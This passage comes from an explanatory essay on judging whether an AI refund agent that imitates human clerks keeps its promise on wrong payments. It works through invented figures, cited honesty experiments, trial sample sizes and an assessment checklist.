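Independence is the condition most likely to fail. Suppose the 30,000 conversations come from 3,000 customers who write ten times each, and each customer either always cheats or never does. The shop then has only 3,000 independent trials, which support the claim that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 customers cheat. Undetected incidents also weaken the claim. If the shop notices only half of all frauds, 30,000 conversations with no detected fraud support a true rate below 1 in 5,000.

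A clean trial also provides evidence about the customers who took part in it, but almost none about a fraudster who starts rehearsing on a copy of the program the following month. The shop therefore needs a separate test in which skilled people try to beat the program. When the developer updates the program or the shop changes the notice, the count should start again unless there is good evidence that the change makes no difference.

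Because real customers bear the risk during the trial, the shop can expand it in stages. At first, it might let the program grant refunds of up to £20, with the clerk checking each one before payment. After 300 conversations in which she finds nothing to correct, the shop can claim that such errors occur in fewer than 1 in 100 conversations, and after 3,000, in fewer than 1 in 1,000. The later stages, without her checks, need their own counts because she may have prevented incidents in the earlier ones.

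Directly measuring the rate of very rare disasters is impractical. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a billion, the shop would need three billion clean conversations, which at 200 a day would take about 41,000 years. The shop has to limit what the program can do instead, for example by giving it no access to customers' addresses.

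## One assessment worked through with numbers

Suppose a retailer trains an AI agent to copy the clerks who decide its refunds, and promises that the agent will wrongly grant refunds no more often than the clerks do. All the numbers about this retailer are invented, but the experiments cited are real. In this section, a "claim" means a customer's request for a refund.

Clerks working under their own names handled 10,000 claims, of which 200 (2%) were false. They approved 20 of the false claims (10%), so they wrongly paid 0.20% of all claims (0.02 × 0.10). This is the human baseline.

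The retailer can measure the 2% only by investigating a random sample, because a false claim that fooled a clerk looks like a true one in the records. The real share may be much higher in some businesses. The National Retail Federation's *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025) puts fraud at 9% of all returns.

In the best case for imitation, the retailer's agent handles every kind of claim in the records exactly as the clerks did.

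### Adding the label

The agent works under a notice that it is an AI, and the share of false claims rises to 6%. It approves 10% of the false claims, as the clerks would, so it wrongly pays 60 claims in 10,000, or 0.60%. The promise has already failed, even though the agent made the same decisions a clerk would have made.

A threefold rise has a precedent in the laboratory. *Honesty in the Digital Age* (Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche, 2018) describes the experiment mentioned in the previous section, in which people tossed a coin ten times in private and earned two Swiss francs for each success they reported. They reported about 7.6% of their failures as successes when they spoke to a person by voice call, and 23.4% when they typed the results into an online form. With an automated system that used the experimenters' recorded voices, the figure was about 20%.

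Nobody could catch those participants, whereas a retailer can catch customers who lie. Espartel, Rohden and Araújo, in *No one is watching*, tested situations closer to a refund. They asked 94 people how much a traveller would claim for luggage worth £500 if the airline paid up to £1,500 without proof. The average answer was £726 when an employee handled the claim and £807 when an AI did. In a later study, 196 people chose whether to keep or report a £200 discount given in error. The estimated odds of keeping it were 1.37 times as high with an AI agent as with a human, but the difference was not statistically significant. At that ratio, the retailer's false claims would rise only to 2.7% and its wrong payments to 0.27%. So 6% is possible, but an assessor should treat it as a pessimistic guess until the retailer has its own data.

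### Adding a kind of claim the clerks never saw

Next, suppose half the false claims are of a kind that no customer ever made to a clerk. The agent has no example to copy and approves 40% of them. Per 10,000 claims, it now pays 30 of the 300 familiar false claims and 120 of the 300 new ones, so 150 payments, or 1.5% of all claims, are wrong.

New kinds of false claim appear. RMIT Vietnam's *Generative AI and the rise of e-commerce deviant behaviour* reports that shoppers in China have used AI-generated pictures to make fresh fruit look rotten or mugs look cracked, and claimed refunds without returning the goods. People can send such pictures to human clerks too, so if the retailer compared the agent's results this year with the clerks' results from three years ago, it would blame the label for a change that would have happened anyway.

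### Splitting the rise

Wrong payments have risen by 1.3 percentage points, from 0.20% to 1.5%. The changed mix of claims accounts for 0.4 points, because tripling the number of false claims would have raised the rate to 0.60% even if the agent had handled them all as the clerks handled familiar ones. Missing coverage accounts for the other 0.9 points, because the agent approves 40% of the 300 new claims instead of 10%.

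*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a general method for splitting a drop in a model's performance in this way, with a remedy for each part. The developer can give familiar hard cases more weight in training if they have become more common, but has to collect examples of new ones. Reweighting can't help here, because the agent already matches the clerks on familiar claims and the clerks let 10% through. Better imitation could remove at most the 0.9 points.

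The split depends on how the two periods are compared. Cai and colleagues compare performance on the cases that both periods share. If the assessor sorts claims into true, familiar false and new false, their formula attributes about 0.04 points to the changed mix and 1.26 to the new cases. They warn that this division can be somewhat arbitrary. The split of 0.4 and 0.9 is more useful to this retailer because it shows what would remain if the retailer fixed the agent's handling of new claims.

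The overall rate also doesn't show which claims the agent gets wrong. It makes a wrong payment on 1.5% of all claims, but it approves two in five claims that rely on one kind of lie. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method that searches for the subgroups in which a model's performance has fallen most. For a retailer, sorting investigated claims by type may be enough.

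### What each test would have shown

| Test | What the assessor would see | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the agent with clerks on old claims | Perfect agreement, 0.20% wrong payments | Everything the label changes |
| Have testers submit false claims | 10% approval of familiar kinds, and 40% of the new kind if a tester thinks of it | How often customers lie |
| Put clerks behind the label | 6% false claims, half of them of a new kind | How the agent treats the new kind |
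| Run the agent on those same claims without paying | 40% approval of the new kind | How liars would adapt to the agent |
| Put the agent behind the label | 1.5% wrong payments | How much of the rise comes from customers |

The retailer should randomly divide its customers among clerks working under their own names, clerks behind the label, and the agent behind the label, during the same weeks. This would let it find the extra lies and the new kind, and separate their effects.

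If the clerks approve 10% of the new false claims, the rates of wrong payments in the three groups will be 0.20%, 0.60% and 1.5%. But the new claims might fool the clerks too. If they approved 25% of them, the middle group's rate would be 1.05%. The label would then account for 0.85 points of the rise and the agent's poor copying for only 0.45. The split into 0.4 and 0.9 therefore assumes that the clerks approve 10% of the new false claims, which only this trial can check.

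The clerks should not know which notice a customer has seen, just as the players in the bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues did not know their own labels. The retailer should also record how many people in each group abandon their claims, because if the AI notice drives away honest customers, the share of false claims will rise even though nobody has become less honest.

### How many claims the trial needs

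Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for the number of cases needed in each group to tell two rates apart. With 80% power and a 5% significance level, it is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. For 0.2% and 0.6%, the top of the fraction is about 0.0625 and the bottom is 0.000016, so each group needs about 3,900 claims. The retailer would expect about 8 wrong payments among the clerks under their own names and 23 among those behind the label. If 10% of customers are likely to drop out, it should start with about 4,300 per group. The extra numbers don't correct the bias if one notice drives away more honest people than the other.

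With 80% power, a trial of this size would miss a real rise to 0.6% one time in five, and would usually miss smaller rises. The retailer would need about 75,000 claims per group to tell 0.20% from 0.27%, the figure suggested by the study of mistaken discounts. A trial of 3,900 that finds no significant difference therefore doesn't establish that the agent wrongly pays "no more often".

The retailer can save effort by separately measuring the share of claims that are false and the share of false claims that the agent approves. If it fully investigates every claim in a small trial, about 380 claims per group are enough to tell a 2% share of false claims from 6%. Testers can then submit false claims to the agent, and about 32 of each kind are enough to tell 10% approval from 40%. Multiplying the two shares gives an estimate of wrong payments from a few hundred claims, but only if the testers'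 false claims resemble those of customers.

### Changing the inputs

The promise holds as long as the false claims the agent approves make up no more than 0.20% of all claims. If 6% of claims are false, the agent can approve at most one in thirty of them.

| Invented case | False claims | Share of those approved | Wrong payments | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, familiar lies only | 6% | 10% | 0.60% | No |
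| Label, half the lies new | 6% | 25% | 1.50% | No |
| The same, but half of customers unaware | 4% | 21% | 0.85% | No |
| More honest customers, familiar lies only | 1% | 10% | 0.10% | Yes |
| More honest customers, half the lies new | 1% | 25% | 0.25% | No |
| Stricter agent, approvals halved | 6% | 12.5% | 0.75% | No |
| Very strict agent | 6% | 3% | 0.18% | Yes |

The case with unaware customers assumes that they lie exactly as often as they did to the clerks. It also assumes that liars are no more likely than others to notice the label, which is doubtful. In a second experiment by Maréchal and colleagues, people could report to a person or use the online form. Those who had reported suspiciously many successes in an earlier round were more likely to choose the form. If would-be liars seek out the machine, wrong payments could still be close to 1.5% even if half of customers don't realize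 they are dealing with one.

Customers might become more honest if they expect a machine to catch more lies. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, tested this with 170 students who drew a number in private and could earn more by reporting a higher one, at the risk of a penalty if a check exposed the lie. When the students knew the rules of the check, 47.9% lied to a human auditor and 48.7% to a machine. When the rules were hidden, those who lied to the machine exaggerated by 3.7 on average, compared with 3.1 for those who lied to a human. The experiment gives some hope that disclosing the rules can remove the extra dishonesty, but no sign that people lie less to machines. Even if the number of lies halved, the promise would still fail if half of the remaining lies were new, as the table shows.

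Both this experiment and the luggage study suggest that people dealing with a machine can tell larger lies without clearly lying more often. A guarantee about how often the agent wrongly pays doesn't limit the size of those payments, so the assessor should also add up the money wrongly paid.

In the last two cases, a retailer gives its agent less discretion than its clerks. A clerk might pay a doubtful claim because the customer sounds upset, while the agent pays only if the evidence meets a written rule. Halving approvals isn't enough, but cutting them to 3% is. At 3%, however, the agent no longer copies the clerks and, like the shop's photograph rule, may turn away honest people. If it rejected an extra 2% of the 9,400 true claims, 188 customers would lose refunds that the clerks would have paid.

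The retailer could instead promise that the agent will make wrong payments no more often than clerks *behind the same label*. If the retailer closed the coverage gap, both rates would be 0.60%, so this promise would hold but the original would still fail. The assessor should therefore get the retailer to choose one of the two promises in writing.

### Checklist

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
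|---|---|
| Does the promise cover the system's actions, the events that follow, or what others can gain by misusing it? | A written promise that names the bad event and the human rate |
| How far is the system still a copy of people? | An account of all training after imitation, and agreement with the demonstrators on cases held back from training |
| What did others believe about the people whose record serves as the baseline? | Dated records with the notice then in use, and the same people's results behind the machine's label |
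| Who will know that a machine is acting? | The notices in each country and channel, and surveys of both the demonstrators' and the system's counterparts |
| Do people respond differently to the same behaviour? | A randomised trial with people behind the label |
| Have new kinds of case appeared? | Recent cases sorted by kind and compared with the training records |
| How does the system handle them? | Its decisions on test cases of each kind, beside the demonstrators' decisions on the same cases |
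| Do banks, websites or regulators have separate rules for machines? | The rules themselves, and tests of what the system does after a refusal |
| Can opponents practise? | The success rate of the best attack by testers who have a copy and plenty of time |
| Would the trial have detected a rise that matters? | A sample size fixed in advance, dropout counts for each group, and investigation of approved cases |
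| When does the evidence expire? | A monitoring plan, a list of changes that require new tests, and a limit at which people take over |
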